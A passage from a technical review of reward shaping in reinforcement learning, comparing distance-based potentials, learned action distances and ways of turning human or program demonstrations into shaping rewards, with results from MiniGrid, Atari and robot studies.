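On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential beat the sparse reward by 0.27 with the larger view and 0.35 with the smaller one. It beat the straight-line potential by 0.39 and 0.34, respectively. All four differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the 0.27 difference was barely so (p = 0.0499).

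The straight-line potential made no detectable difference on LavaCrossing. The 95% intervals, from −0.39 to 0.16 for the larger view and from −0.23 to 0.26 for the smaller, are wide enough that the potential could have helped or hurt a lot. On SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, it clearly slowed learning.

The shortest-path potential seems to have helped agents find the opening. In five sparse-reward runs on LavaCrossing, 61% of episodes during the first 50,000 steps ended in lava, but after about 100,000 steps most failures were episodes that ran out of time. In 88% of those, the agent never crossed the line. With the larger view, agents trained with the straight-line potential ran out of time on the near side in 23% of episodes, compared with 6% for those trained with the shortest-path potential. On SimpleCrossing, agents with only the sparse reward did so well that shaping could improve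 little on their results.

The shortest-path potential also encodes the location of the opening, which the agent can't see. The study doesn't separate the benefit of this information from that of shaping. One way to do so would be to give the shortest-path distance directly to PPO's value estimator.

### Deaths and loops

All 20 runs with the progress bonus that ignores retreats failed completely, and the agents went round in loops in almost every episode. The bonus used the same straight-line distance as the potential, so the failures must come from the form of the reward. But the bonus was also large. Its weight was 1, equal to the whole task reward, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that stepping back and forth between two cells could earn about 2.0. In the original corridor, this kind of bonus changes the best policy only when its weight exceeds about 0.2, so the failures don't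 show that a much smaller bonus would also fail.

Both potentials led to more deaths in lava than the sparse reward during the first 500,000 steps. With the larger view, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava under the sparse reward, 28.9% under the shortest-path potential and 53.3% under the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%. This is partly because the potential must be zero when an episode ends, so stepping into lava gives the agent a positive shaping reward. That applies to both potentials, though, so it can't fully explain why the straight-line one was worse. The straight-line potential probably also drew agents up to the lava where there was no opening.

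Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to discourage this by lowering the straight-line potential on cells next to lava. This did not speed up learning or reduce deaths. The opening is in the same row as the lava, so the change also made the only way through less attractive. Since a fatal step earns −Φ(s), lowering the potential beside the lava also increases the shaping reward for stepping into the lava.

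The shortest-path potential also failed unexpectedly. On SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, 3 of its 10 runs got stuck in loops and never learned, while the other 7 ended with success rates of 94% or more. None of the sparse-reward runs failed there. In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time collected more total reward than a successful one, because a negative potential gives a small positive reward at every step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore added 1 to the potential, which turns that reward into a small penalty. Two of 10 new runs still never learned, so the per-step reward can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that the agent may have been unable to estimate the shaped values from such a small view, or that the automatic rescaling of rewards interfered, but they tested neither idea.

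A smaller view did not detectably change how much shaping helped on the registered measure, the number of steps from the crossing to the goal. But that part of the route is short, and the estimates were again imprecise.

The study covers two small games and uses one set of PPO settings, not tuned for each reward. Those settings included no bonus for varied behaviour, which may have made it harder for agents to break out of loops. The study also didn't test Sibling Rivalry or any other method that works without a map. Its results on deaths and on the stuck shortest-path runs are exploratory.

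### Distances learned from experience

Even with a map, counting cells doesn't give quite the right distance, because in MiniGrid the agent has to turn before it can move in a new direction. The cell in front of it is one action away, and the cell behind it is three. The *minimum action distance* is the smallest number of actions that gives the agent any chance of getting from one state to another. In the corridor it is 14 from the start to the goal, and infinite from any state with the key to any state without it, because the agent can't put the key down.

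If a program can list all the states and the moves between them, it can compute this distance exactly. Otherwise it can learn an estimate from recorded play, as in *Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2025). If a recording passes through one state and reaches another seven steps later, the distance between them is at most seven. A neural network assigns coordinates to each state, and a formula turns two sets of coordinates into a distance. Training moves the distances towards the recorded step counts, penalises any that exceed them and pushes randomly chosen states apart. The formula ensures that going from A to C is never longer than going from A to B and then from B to C. This lets the network combine separate recordings, such as one that ends at the key and another that starts there.

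The method doesn't need to know the actions or rewards in the recordings. But its formula must allow the distance from one state to another to differ from the distance back, or it can't represent changes the agent can't undo, such as picking up a key it never loses. A simple planner guided by the learned distance reached the goal in 93% to 100% of cases on six of seven maze tasks, and in 80% on the seventh, which used a simulated four-legged robot. The planner could try out moves in the real simulator, so these results are good evidence that the distances were accurate, but not that they would work as rewards.

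Direct evidence on shaping is more mixed. *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Steccanella and Jonsson, 2022) used an earlier version of the learned distance as a shaping potential in four control tasks. This sped up learning in Mountain Car but made little difference in the other three, including Cart Pole, where no single state is the goal.

Collecting the recordings was also difficult. A car driven at random never gets out of the valley, so the recordings came from agents that were already learning the task. Getting such recordings takes much of the exploration that shaping is supposed to save, although the same distance can then be reused for other goals in the same environment.

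Venugopal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Reward Shaping*, train entirely on existing recordings, without further exploration. They train a model to predict which states tend to follow each action in the data, then reward actions whose predicted future states lie closer to the goal. Across 13 simulated movement and manipulation tasks, this improved performance 2.2 times over the same algorithm with sparse rewards. Their proof that the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged depends on assumptions about how the environment works and how much of it the recordings cover.

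Learned distances can still fail at walls. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, examined 2,336 pairs of points in a U-shaped maze where the straight line pointed the wrong way. After 10 million steps of training, moving to reduce the learned distance gave a correct first move for 71% of the pairs with their method and 65% with an older method. Their method also ranked distances much more accurately overall, but agents trained with either method had almost the same average success rate in the maze.

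Minimum action distance ignores how likely a move is to succeed, which is a weakness in games where moves can fail at random. If a jump across lava works one time in a hundred, the jump still counts as a single step, and a potential built from this distance would encourage the agent to try it.

All these methods depend on what the recordings cover. An agent that has never got past a wall has no data from the other side, so its learned distance to a goal there is little more than a guess. One human playthrough that goes through an opening in the wall would supply some of the missing data.

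## Turning demonstrations into a shaping reward

A recorded playthrough shows a way around the walls and the order in which to reach the targets. The designer still needs a rule that turns the recording into a potential for every state, including the many the player never visited.

### Comparing each move with the recording

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, give a potential Φ(s, a) to each combination of a state and an action. It is high if the player took the same action in a similar state. The program computes it as follows:

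1. Rescale every variable in the state so that it runs from 0 to 1.
2. Collect all the recorded moves in which the player took action a.
3. For each of them, measure the similarity between s and the recorded state s_d as exp(−|s − s_d|²/2σ), where |s − s_d| is the straight-line distance between the rescaled states. This is a Gaussian, or bell curve. It equals 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they get further apart, and σ sets its width.
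4. Use the highest similarity as Φ(s, a), or 0 if the player never took action a.

Take a recording of the shortest solution of the corridor, with σ = 0.2. It contains 14 moves: left from cells 4, 3, 2 and 1 without the key, then right from cells 0 to 9 with it. Rescaling divides the cell number by 10 and leaves the key as 0 or 1. Some of the resulting potentials are:

| State | Left | Stay | Right |
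|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 without the key (start) | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Cell 9 without the key | 0.54 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Cell 4 with the key | 0.08 | 0 | 1 |

The player moved left from the start, so left has a potential of 1 there. The player also moved right from cell 4, but only with the key. That state is at a distance of 1, so right gets exp(−1/0.4) = 0.08. The potential also correctly favors left in cell 9 without the key, a state that isn't in the recording. The nearest recorded left move was from cell 4, half a corridor away, and its similarity of 0.54 is well above the value for right.

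This depends on the rescaling. Without it, having the key would count for no more than one cell of distance. In cell 9 without the key, the closest match would then be the player's final move, which was to go right from cell 9 with the key, so the potential would favour walking into the locked door.

The potential also depends on the width, σ. With σ = 0.001, the potential for left drops to 0.007 in cell 5 and to practically nothing beyond it, so an agent that sets off in the wrong direction gets no help. With σ = 5, right has a potential of 0.90 at the start, barely less than left. Brys and colleagues chose 0.2 for one test game and 0.5 for the other after preliminary experiments, and they say the width has to suit each game.

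### Starting estimates or a shaping reward

The simplest way to use Φ(s, a) is to initialize a Q-learning agent's value estimates with it. In the corridor, every recorded move starts with an estimate of 1, and every other action on the route starts at 0.08 or less. Apart from its random exploratory moves, the agent copies the player and reaches the goal in 14 steps on its first attempt, while a random agent needs about 255. The starting estimates for the recorded moves are also close to their true values, which lie between 0.88 and 1.

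The other way is to add a shaping reward,

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the agent's next action. A potential that depends on the action needs an extra step to keep the best policy unchanged. The terms cancel as they do for an ordinary potential, which leaves a return of G − Φ(s₀, a₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, but it does choose its first action. At the start of the corridor, the shaped value is 0.878 − 1 = −0.12 for left, 0.87 for staying and 0.78 for right. An agent that picked the highest of these would stand still, because the shaping subtracts the most from the move that the player made.

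Adding Φ(s, a) back whenever the agent chooses an action restores the original values. Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, include this step in their method and point out that the best policy generally changes without it. Brys and colleagues cite the invariance result for such potentials but don't mention the step.

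### Cart Pole and Mario

Brys and colleagues compared their method with three others: Q-learning without demonstrations, a decision tree trained only to imitate the recorded demonstration, and HAT (Human-Agent Transfer), which trains such a tree and uses its predictions as starting estimates. For each kind of demonstration, they made ten recordings and used each in ten trials, so every result is an average of 100 trials.

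In Cart Pole, the pole-balancing task, the demonstrator was a well-trained agent that made a random move 5% of the time. The recordings ranged from 1 to 4,096 steps. Agents with the demonstration potential learned to play nearly optimally from recordings orders of magnitude shorter than HAT or the decision tree needed. Brys and colleagues note that two well-chosen moves can demonstrate a good policy in this game, which makes it an unusually easy case for a method that generalises from single moves.

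With the longest recordings, HAT and plain imitation instead did better than the demonstration potential. A recording of 4,096 steps contains about 200 random moves. The decision tree smooths most of these out because it is fitted to the whole recording, whereas the potential keeps the best match for each action and so preserves every mistake. Suppose the player in the corridor first walks to the locked door and then turns back for the key. The recording now contains both left and right from cell 4 without the key, and both moves have a potential of 1, however many other recordings go straight to the key.

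The second game was a public version of Super Mario Bros, in which the agent collects points for finishing a level, picking up coins and so on. Each agent received a recording of a single run. The demonstrators were of four kinds, with these average scores:

- a poorly trained agent, 962 points;
- a program that chose at random among three ways of moving right, 1,250 points;
- a human, 1,924 points;
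- a nearly optimal agent, 2,619 points.

With all four demonstrators, the demonstration potential did at least as well as the other methods, both on average over 1,000 episodes of training and at the end. Its advantage was mainly faster learning. The human recordings were the hardest to imitate, although the human outscored two of the other demonstrators. People react slowly and pause to think, so they act differently at different times in the same situation.

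The Mario agents used the potential only as starting estimates. Brys and colleagues report that adding the shaping reward as well made the results worse, while in Cart Pole the combination worked best. They suspect that the Mario agent's limited view caused this, since it covered little more than the nearest enemy and a few facts about the agent's own condition. The difference could also arise if the program did not add the potential back when choosing actions. Either way, a designer has to test which use of the potential suits a game.

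### A reward that explains the player

A second test of the method, by some of the same researchers, was less favourable. *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2016) applied it to a maze, using ten recorded human demonstrations. In the first episode, agents with demonstrations lost 324 points, about as many as the human, while agents without them lost 3,730. But over all 150 episodes, the agents with demonstrations lost slightly more in total.

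The starting estimates seem to explain this. The agent loses a point for each step in this maze, so the true values are in the negative hundreds, but the potential is never below zero. Every move the agent tries soon looks worse than the moves it hasn't tried, so it leaves the good route it started with.

Suay and colleagues proposed to replace the similarity measure with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would account for it. Their version describes each state by a set of features, f₁, f₂ and so on, and finds weights for them:

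R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …

The weights give a high value to states like those in the recordings. The *static* method uses R(s) as the potential. This potential doesn't depend on the action, and it combines all the recordings into one formula, so a single odd move has little influence. In the maze, the static agents had the worst first episode, losing 7,973 points, but they overtook the human after 90 episodes. Agents without demonstrations took 110 episodes, and those with the similarity potential took 136.

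The *dynamic* method learns a second set of action values from the recovered reward during training and uses them as a changing potential. It did best in a version of Mario with 27 state variables, where its agents overtook the human after about 4,000 episodes. Agents without demonstrations took 11,000, those using the static method 10,000 and those using the similarity potential 12,000. After 20,000 episodes, the similarity agents averaged 1,268 points, close to the human's 1,224. Agents without demonstrations averaged 1,410, but the difference between these two groups of agents was not statistically significant (p = 0.059). Longer recordings made the dynamic agents learn faster but had no detectable effect on their final scores.

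However, the dynamic method doesn't have the guarantee that Suay and colleagues claimed for it. It sets up the second set of values so that, once they settle, F equals the recovered reward R. The agent then trains on the task reward plus an arbitrary extra reward, which is what potential-based shaping was supposed to avoid. If R were the closeness bonus of weight 0.1, the agent would again do best by waiting beside the key. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) identified the flaw in the underlying construction and confirmed it in theory and in experiments.

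### Potentials that cover more states

Comparing each state with stored moves is impractical when the agent sees only a picture of the screen. Hussein, Elyan and colleagues, in *Deep Reward Shaping from Demonstrations*, instead trained a neural network to predict the player's action from the picture, with a target of 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. They used the network's highest output in each state as the potential. This potential depends only on the state, so the agent doesn't need to add anything back.

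The drawback is that the potential is about 1 everywhere on the recorded route, so it should draw a stray agent back to the route but doesn't indicate which way to follow it. Agents with this potential still learned faster than agents without it on grids of 5 by 5, 15 by 15 and 30 by 30 cells, and the gain was larger on the larger grids. The five recordings came from an optimal, deterministic program, and the start and goal never moved, so the recordings were presumably identical. The result therefore shows how much one optimal route helps in a fixed level.

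A potential that rises along the route solves the problem of direction. In *Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2022) set the potential of each recorded state to the discounted reward that the demonstrator went on to collect from there. In the corridor, this is 0.878 at the start, 0.886 after one step and 1 beside the goal. A network estimates the potential of the other states. Its outputs there would be more or less random, so they train it to output 0 for states drawn at random from the whole space.

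They also use a larger discount factor for training than for computing the potential, so that correct steps earn a positive reward. If both factors are 0.99, each correct step earns 0.99 × 0.886 − 0.878 = 0. If the agent trains with 0.999, that step earns 0.008, staying loses 0.001 and stepping off the route to cell 5 loses 0.878. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to stay near the recording. But if it reaches cell 6 or 7 without the key, the potential is 0 before and after the next step, so the shaping reward doesn't guide it back.

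Guo and colleagues designed this method for tasks that differ somewhat from the recorded one. Their simulated robot arm had 40 recordings of putting a peg into one hole and had to learn to do the same with holes of other shapes or in other places. An agent that only replays or imitates the recordings keeps failing in the new task and learns to avoid the recorded route, although most of it is still useful. The potential still rewarded the approach to the hole, and agents trained with it learned faster and succeeded more often than those trained with the existing methods. A key-and-door game whose door moves a few cells in each level is similar.

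Wu and colleagues use *generative models*, which learn what typical recorded moves look like. One version estimates the probability p(s, a) of a state and action occurring together in the recordings, and sets Φ(s, a) = c log(p(s, a) + ε), where c sets the scale and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The other trains one network to produce fake moves and a second to tell them from real ones, and uses the second network's score for Φ. Both versions handle states with many variables better than a similarity measure does, but width is still a problem. Learning can get stuck at a local optimum if the model's output is sharply peaked around the recorded moves, so the designer has to tune how smooth the output is.

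### Using the distance and the recording together

Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017), in *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, combined straight-line distance with demonstrations in a task where an agent sees a board with up to 20 blocks and reads an instruction such as to put one block to the right of another. Other blocks may be in the way. Their shaping reward is the sum of two terms:

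- the change in a distance potential, which is minus the straight-line distance to the target position, measured in block widths;
- the change in a trajectory potential, a simplified version of the one by Brys and colleagues. It is 1 if the nearest recorded state is less than one block width away and the agent takes the action recorded there. Otherwise it is a fixed negative number, −δ.

The second term compares the agent's current move with its previous one, so the reward for following the recording arrives immediately.

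In the U-shaped corridor, a straight-line potential of −d/10 makes the first step away from the key worth about 0.02 less than waiting. A recorded playthrough contains that step, so the trajectory term favours it over waiting by 1 + δ, which outweighs the loss. When the agent is far from anything in the recording, the trajectory potential is −δ for every action, so only the distance term guides the agent.

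Misra and colleagues measured how far, in block widths, the blocks ended up from their correct positions. These are the average errors in their comparison:

| Training | Average error |
|---|---|
| Both shaping terms | 3.60 |
| Distance term only | 3.74 |
| Trajectory term only | 4.33 |
| Imitation of the demonstrations only | 4.65 |
| No movement at all | 5.95 |
| Plain penalty for distance, in place of the task reward | 8.36 |

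The distance term thus contributed more than the trajectory term. But the comparison understates the value of demonstrations, because the agents in all the shaped versions had first learned to imitate them. With neither the imitation training nor the trajectory term, the error rose to 5.45. Each figure is the best of three runs, so the small gap between the first two rows may not be meaningful.

The plain distance penalty did worse than no shaping. It was applied at every step, like a negative version of the closeness bonus, and was not a difference of potentials. The agents trained only on immediate rewards, so a reward for being in a good place gave them little guidance about which move to make. The invariance theorem concerns the total return, so it does not apply to agents trained this way.

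Misra and colleagues got most of the benefit of demonstrations by using them for only 12.5% of the training examples and just the goal position for the rest. That is still about 1,500 demonstrations, all computed by a program as shortest paths. Someone recording a few playthroughs by hand can't count on the same result.

### Recordings without actions

A video of someone playing shows the states but not which buttons the player pressed. Wang, Warnell and Stone (2023), in *D-Shape*, need only one such recording. At each time step, they give the agent the player's next state as a temporary goal, g, and use a potential of minus the distance to it:

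Φ(s, g) = −d(s, g).

The goal moves on at every step, whether or not the agent has reached it. In the corridor, it starts at cell 3 and moves to cell 2 after one step. If we divide distances by 10, a step left earns 0.99 × (−0.1) + 0.1 = 0.001, staying loses 0.098, and a step right loses 0.197. The agent sees the current goal as part of its state, so the potential depends only on the state and the shaping doesn't change the best policy for the task.

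The method also uses hindsight experience replay to relabel past moves with new goals, and it recomputes the shaping reward for them.

On empty square grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30 cells, D-Shape learned faster than Q-learning alone, an adapted version of Brys and colleagues' method, and a plain penalty for distance from the player's next state. Removing parts of the method showed that most of the gain came from the shaping and the rest from the relabelled goals. Giving the agent the goals without shaping or relabelling did not help.

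These grids had no walls, keys or doors, and the fixed timetable could cause problems in games that have them. Suppose an agent in the corridor is still at the start after seven steps. By then the player has fetched the key and is about to return to cell 4, so if d counts only cells, the agent already matches the next goal, even though it has no key. From then on the goals lead it right, towards a door it can't open. Including the key in d would increase the agent's distance from these goals, but they would still lead it towards the door instead of the key.

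### Potentials from five robot demonstrations

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, May 2026) introduces FLORA, a method that learns a potential from five recorded demonstrations and writes it as a short program. FLORA first tracks points on the robot's gripper, the object and the target through each video, so that the potential depends on their relative positions and not on how the scene looks. A language model then proposes programs that turn these positions into a measure of progress, and a numerical search adjusts the thresholds and weights in each program.

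The search scores each program without running the robot. The score depends on how steadily the program's output rises during the demonstrations, how well it identifies the current stage of the task, and how often the resulting shaping reward is at least zero. The numerical search uses three of the five demonstrations, and the other two help reveal programs that overfit those three. After each round, the language model receives the scores and revises its best programs.

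In the corridor, a potential that rises with time along a recording would reward the walk to the key, even though that walk leads away from the goal.

Xu and colleagues compared FLORA on real robot tasks with the sparse reward and with ReWiND, a reward model trained on the same demonstrations plus a large collection of robot videos. After 20 minutes of training with FLORA, the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts at opening a box and all 20 at inserting a peg. With ReWiND it succeeded in 8 and 5, and with the sparse reward in none. ReWiND caught up within 40 minutes. On a harder task, unscrewing a light bulb, the robot succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts after an hour of training with FLORA and in none with the other two rewards. Besides the five recordings, the robots received 5 to 20 demonstrations to start off their policies.

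Three demonstrations were not enough, and ten were little better than five. Xu and colleagues tested how well the learned rewards ranked successful, partly successful and random attempts when the objects were in new positions. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, the average over eight simulated tasks was 0.42 with three demonstrations, 0.57 with five and 0.58 with ten.

Where the demonstrations took place mattered more. On one task, five demonstrations gave a score of 0.92 when they covered the full range of positions, 0.71 when they covered half of it and 0.17 when they covered an eighth. In a game whose levels vary, a designer should therefore record demonstrations on a few quite different levels before recording another on the same level.

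When Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network, the network's output followed the course of new successful attempts even more closely, but it was worse at telling successes from failures. It was trained only on successes, and a network can fit those by learning little more than how much time has passed. The program restricts what the potential can depend on, which seems to be why it works better with so little data.

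FLORA also adds a bonus for the highest level of progress the agent has reached so far, which the agent keeps even if it later drops the object. This made learning more stable in the experiments. The bonus is also a potential, so it must be zero when the game ends to leave the best policy unchanged, and the agent therefore loses the whole bonus at the final step. The bonus can improve the feedback during an attempt, but using it to make one failed attempt worth more in total than another could change the best policy.

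The method has trouble when a task requires going back. If a peg jams, the robot must pull it out a little and try again, but the potential falls as the peg comes out. The potential may also penalize collecting a blue key before a red one if the player always collects the red key first in the demonstrations, even though the game allows either order.

### What a poor recording costs

With a correctly applied potential, a bad demonstration can slow learning but doesn't change which policy is best. Wu and colleagues tested this with recordings in which a robot arm lifted a peg much too high before inserting it and was pushed away from the best route at points it had to pass through. Agents trained with either of the team's two potentials still found the optimal policy. An agent trained both to maximise reward and to imitate the recordings found it only when the weight on imitation was small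 enough.

Wang, Warnell and Stone gave their agents recordings that ended at the wrong place, up to 12 steps from the goal. D-Shape reached the optimal return with all of them. The plain distance penalty also did so at its tuned weight, but at a higher weight it led the agents away from the best policy.

The slowdown can still be serious, and you can't predict it from a recording. One response is to phase out the advice. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* proposes that the agent learn two separate sets of values, one from the task reward and one from the advice. It chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of the two, and the weight on the advice falls from 1 to 0 on a fixed schedule. As Bahrpeyma notes, the reward itself never changes, so under the method's conditions the agent reaches an optimal policy even if the advice is misleading.

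The designer must then also choose the schedule in advance. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a fixed schedule wastes training on bad advice and may drop good advice too early. In the corridor, a designer would want advice from a recording of the shortest route to last until the agent has won a few times, but would want to drop the advice sooner if the recorded player went to the locked door first.

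## Training on demonstrations and a distance reward together

Besides supplying a potential, a recording can help train the agent in four other ways. The agent can copy the player's actions before training starts, keep copying them during training, learn from the recorded steps alongside its own, or start its episodes from states late in the recording. All four can be combined with a distance reward, but only some of them leave the best policy unchanged.

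### Copying, replaying and restarting

In imitation pre-training, also called behaviour cloning, the agent learns to predict the player's action in each recorded state, then starts reinforcement learning from that policy. It can quickly lose this head start. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) tried the method on a simulated robot arm in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*. Their agent had one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value, and they pre-trained only the first. Updates based on the untrained value network erased the copied behaviour almost at once, and the agent ended up no better than one that only imitated.

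An imitation term keeps the copying going. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, introduced a method known as DQfD, which adds such a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

J_E = max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a)] − Q(s, a_E).

Here a_E is the player's action, and the margin l(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The term reaches zero only when the estimated value of the player's action is at least 0.8 higher than that of every other action. At the start of the corridor, the true lead of the best action is 0.009, so this margin would require a gap about ninety times too large. The margin is still useful because, with only a few recordings, most actions have no data and the network's estimates for them are arbitrary. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in each state, so without the margin it would spread these errors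 to other estimates.

The recorded steps can also go into the agent's replay memory, a store of past steps from which many Q-learning agents draw random samples to train on. DQfD deletes the agent's own old steps when the memory is full but never the recorded ones. (PPO can't use such a memory in the ordinary way, because it learns from steps that its current policy has just taken.)

In the corridor, a recording of the shortest solution has 14 steps and a single reward. With every estimate at 0 and a learning rate of 1, the first pass through the recording, from start to finish, changes only the last step's estimate, so the value needs 14 passes to reach the start. DQfD also uses ten-step returns, which add up ten rewards before relying on an estimate and would cut the 14 passes to two. With the route potential from the section on potential-based shaping, every recorded step earns at least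 0.07, so a single pass gives each recorded action a higher estimate than the untried ones.

Salimans and Chen used restarts, moving the starting point back whenever at least 20% of episodes matched the player's score from that point on. Restarts and a distance reward both shorten the wait for useful feedback, so using both may help little more than using one. When Florensa and colleagues added a distance penalty to restarts near the goal, it made hardly any difference in one task and worsened results in the other.

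### A combined procedure

A designer could put these parts together as follows:

1. Choose a shaping reward F, ideally a potential-based one, and give every recorded step the reward r + wF, where r is the task reward and w is the weight on the shaping.
2. Pre-train on the recorded steps alone, reducing the weighted sum J = J_Q + λ₁J_n + λ₂J_E. J_Q is the ordinary Q-learning error, J_n is the same error with ten-step returns, and J_E is the imitation term.
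3. Let the agent play, and store its steps in the same memory with rewards from the same formula.
4. Keep reducing J on a mixture of recorded and new steps, but apply J_E only to the recorded ones.
5. If the game allows it, start some episodes from recorded states, moving back from the end as the agent succeeds.
6. Lower λ₂ and the share of restarted episodes to zero. If F is not potential-based, lower w to zero as well, and recalculate the rewards in memory whenever w changes.

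Steps 2 to 4 follow DQfD except for the shaping, and step 5 follows Salimans and Chen. None of the studies in this section tests the whole procedure.

The relabelling in step 1 is easy to forget, and leaving it out can reverse the agent's preferences. Suppose the recorded steps keep their original rewards, while the agent's own steps earn the route potential's shaping reward. From the recording, the agent learns that fetching the key and finishing is worth 0.88. From its own experience, it learns that waiting at the start earns 0.01 per step, or 1.00 in total. It will prefer waiting to finishing until it has walked the route often enough itself to learn that finishing is worth 1.88 with shaping.

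The parts differ in whether they change the policy that training aims for:

| Part | Can it change which policy is best? |
|---|---|
| Potential-based distance reward | No, with the right discount factor and a potential of zero at the end |
| Other distance rewards | Yes, unless the weight is small enough |
| Imitation pre-training | No, but it can decide which local optimum the agent reaches |
| Recorded steps in memory | No with one-step corrections; ten-step returns can bias the estimates |
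| Restarts | No, if the state contains everything that matters |
| Imitation term | Yes, as long as its weight is above zero |

Ten-step returns credit an action with whatever the player did over the next nine steps, so picking up the key looks worse than it is if the player then wanders about. Restarts are safe in principle because the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. In practice, they show the agent more late states than it would otherwise see, and Nair and colleagues report that restarts inflated its value estimates.

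### When the recording and the reward disagree

A distance reward may penalise a detour that the player was right to make, as the straight-line potential does in the U-shaped corridor. An agent that has learned the detour by copying the player will then unlearn it if it evaluates moves by only the next few rewards.

Keeping the recorded steps in memory can prevent this. The walk from the key to the goal takes ten steps, so a ten-step return includes the win. For the player's first step, that return is 1.11, compared with 0.2 for waiting forever. On a longer detour, a ten-step return would end before the win, and the agent would depend more on the imitation term.

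The imitation term can in turn keep the agent at the player's level. Suppose the player pauses for one step in cell 4 of the original corridor before setting off. The recording then contains both "stay" and "left" from the same state, and an agent that only imitates goes left half the time. Suppose training instead maximises the average return plus λ times the log-probability of each of the two actions, and assume the agent never goes right from the start and plays perfectly everywhere else. The best compromise is then to go left 54% of the time with λ = 0.1, 69% with λ = 0.01 and 91% with λ = 0.001. More training doesn't change these figures. The pause reduces the return only slightly, but the agent would also keep repeating a more harmful mistake if the imitation weight were large enough.

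To avoid such a cap, Nair and colleagues apply the imitation term only where the agent estimates a higher value for the player's action than for its own. If the estimates are accurate, this filter drops the pause, which is worth 0.869, because going left is worth 0.878. However, the estimates include the distance reward. Under the closeness bonus of weight 0.1, waiting beside the key is worth 9.0 and picking it up is worth at most 8.6, so the filter would discard the recorded pick-up, which is the most important step for the agent to copy.

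Constraining a policy to stay close to human actions can help on some tasks and hurt on others. *ReF-HIL* (2026) tested such a constraint on five robot tasks, in a method that also learned from human corrections. The constraint raised success on four of them, including by 18.3 percentage points on cable routing. On the fifth, gear assembly, removing the constraint raised success from 95% to 100% and roughly halved episode length.

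Good recordings also tend to leave out recovery from mistakes. A cloned agent that errs on 1% of its steps has an 87% chance of completing 14 steps without an error, but only a 5% chance of completing 300. An error may put it in a state that the player never visited, such as cell 7 without the key, where it has nothing to copy. A distance reward is defined in every state, so it can lead the agent back if the distance decreases along the correct route from that state.

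Another remedy is to have a person step in when the agent goes wrong. *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a study of robots that assemble industrial connectors, combined recordings with such corrections. Removing the corrections lowered the success rate after three hours of training to 45%, and removing the recordings as well lowered it to 35%. The study also tried a dense reward for moving in the direction of insertion, which failed because it gave almost no information about how to turn the connector. But the agent trained with that reward had no recordings or corrections, so the result doesn't show what a dense reward would add to them.

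### Early results on Atari games

Hester and colleagues recorded a person playing 42 Atari games, between three and twelve times each. They compared DQfD, which learns from these recordings, with a strong version of Q-learning that doesn't use them. DQfD did better over the first million steps in 41 of the games, and Q-learning without recordings took 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the best human recording in 14 games.

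On Montezuma's Revenge, the five recordings scored between 32,300 and 34,900 points. DQfD averaged about 4,700, imitation alone 576, and Q-learning without recordings almost nothing. None of these agents had a distance reward, so the gain came from combining the recordings with practice. Removing either the imitation term or the ten-step returns made DQfD worse. Two earlier methods that only put recordings into the memory also did worse.

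Other methods had overtaken this score by the end of 2018. Ape-X DQfD, a successor to DQfD, reached 29,384 points, and an agent that learned from YouTube videos reached 41,098. Salimans and Chen's agent reached 74,500 using one recording that scored 71,500. They made the recording with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. The agent had no imitation term to keep it close to the recording. It collected more diamonds than the player had, and it used a key that Salimans and Chen hadn't known would reappear after a while.

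However, that agent's average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. The same method failed on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall, and training took too many resources to repeat the runs and check how reliable the method was. It also used no distance reward, so the agent's success came from the restarts. In 2019 Go-Explore, which needs no human recording, averaged more than 650,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge after its designers built in some knowledge of the game.

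### Which aid produced the gain?

To separate the effects of demonstrations and a distance reward, an experiment must compare agents trained with neither, with each alone and with both. Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) tested all four combinations in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*. A simulated robot arm had to insert a peg, a computer drive, a clip and a cable into their sockets. For each task, they recorded 100 demonstrations by guiding a real arm by hand, and each set took 10 to 15 minutes.

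In early tests, a plain distance reward led the arm to a local optimum on the outside of the socket. The researchers therefore built a shaped reward with two stages, first for reaching the opening and then for moving inside. Outside the socket, the distance included the path from the opening to the goal, just as the distance in the corridor covered the whole remaining route.

Agents with recordings beat agents without them on every task, even when only the agents without recordings had the shaped reward. Those agents had all the other improvements to the algorithm, so this is good evidence that the recordings caused the gain. With recordings, the sparse reward worked nearly as well as the shaped one, which suggests that a carefully designed distance reward adds little once the agent has good recordings. But the results cover only insertion tasks of about five seconds, and a single recording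 was enough to learn one of them.

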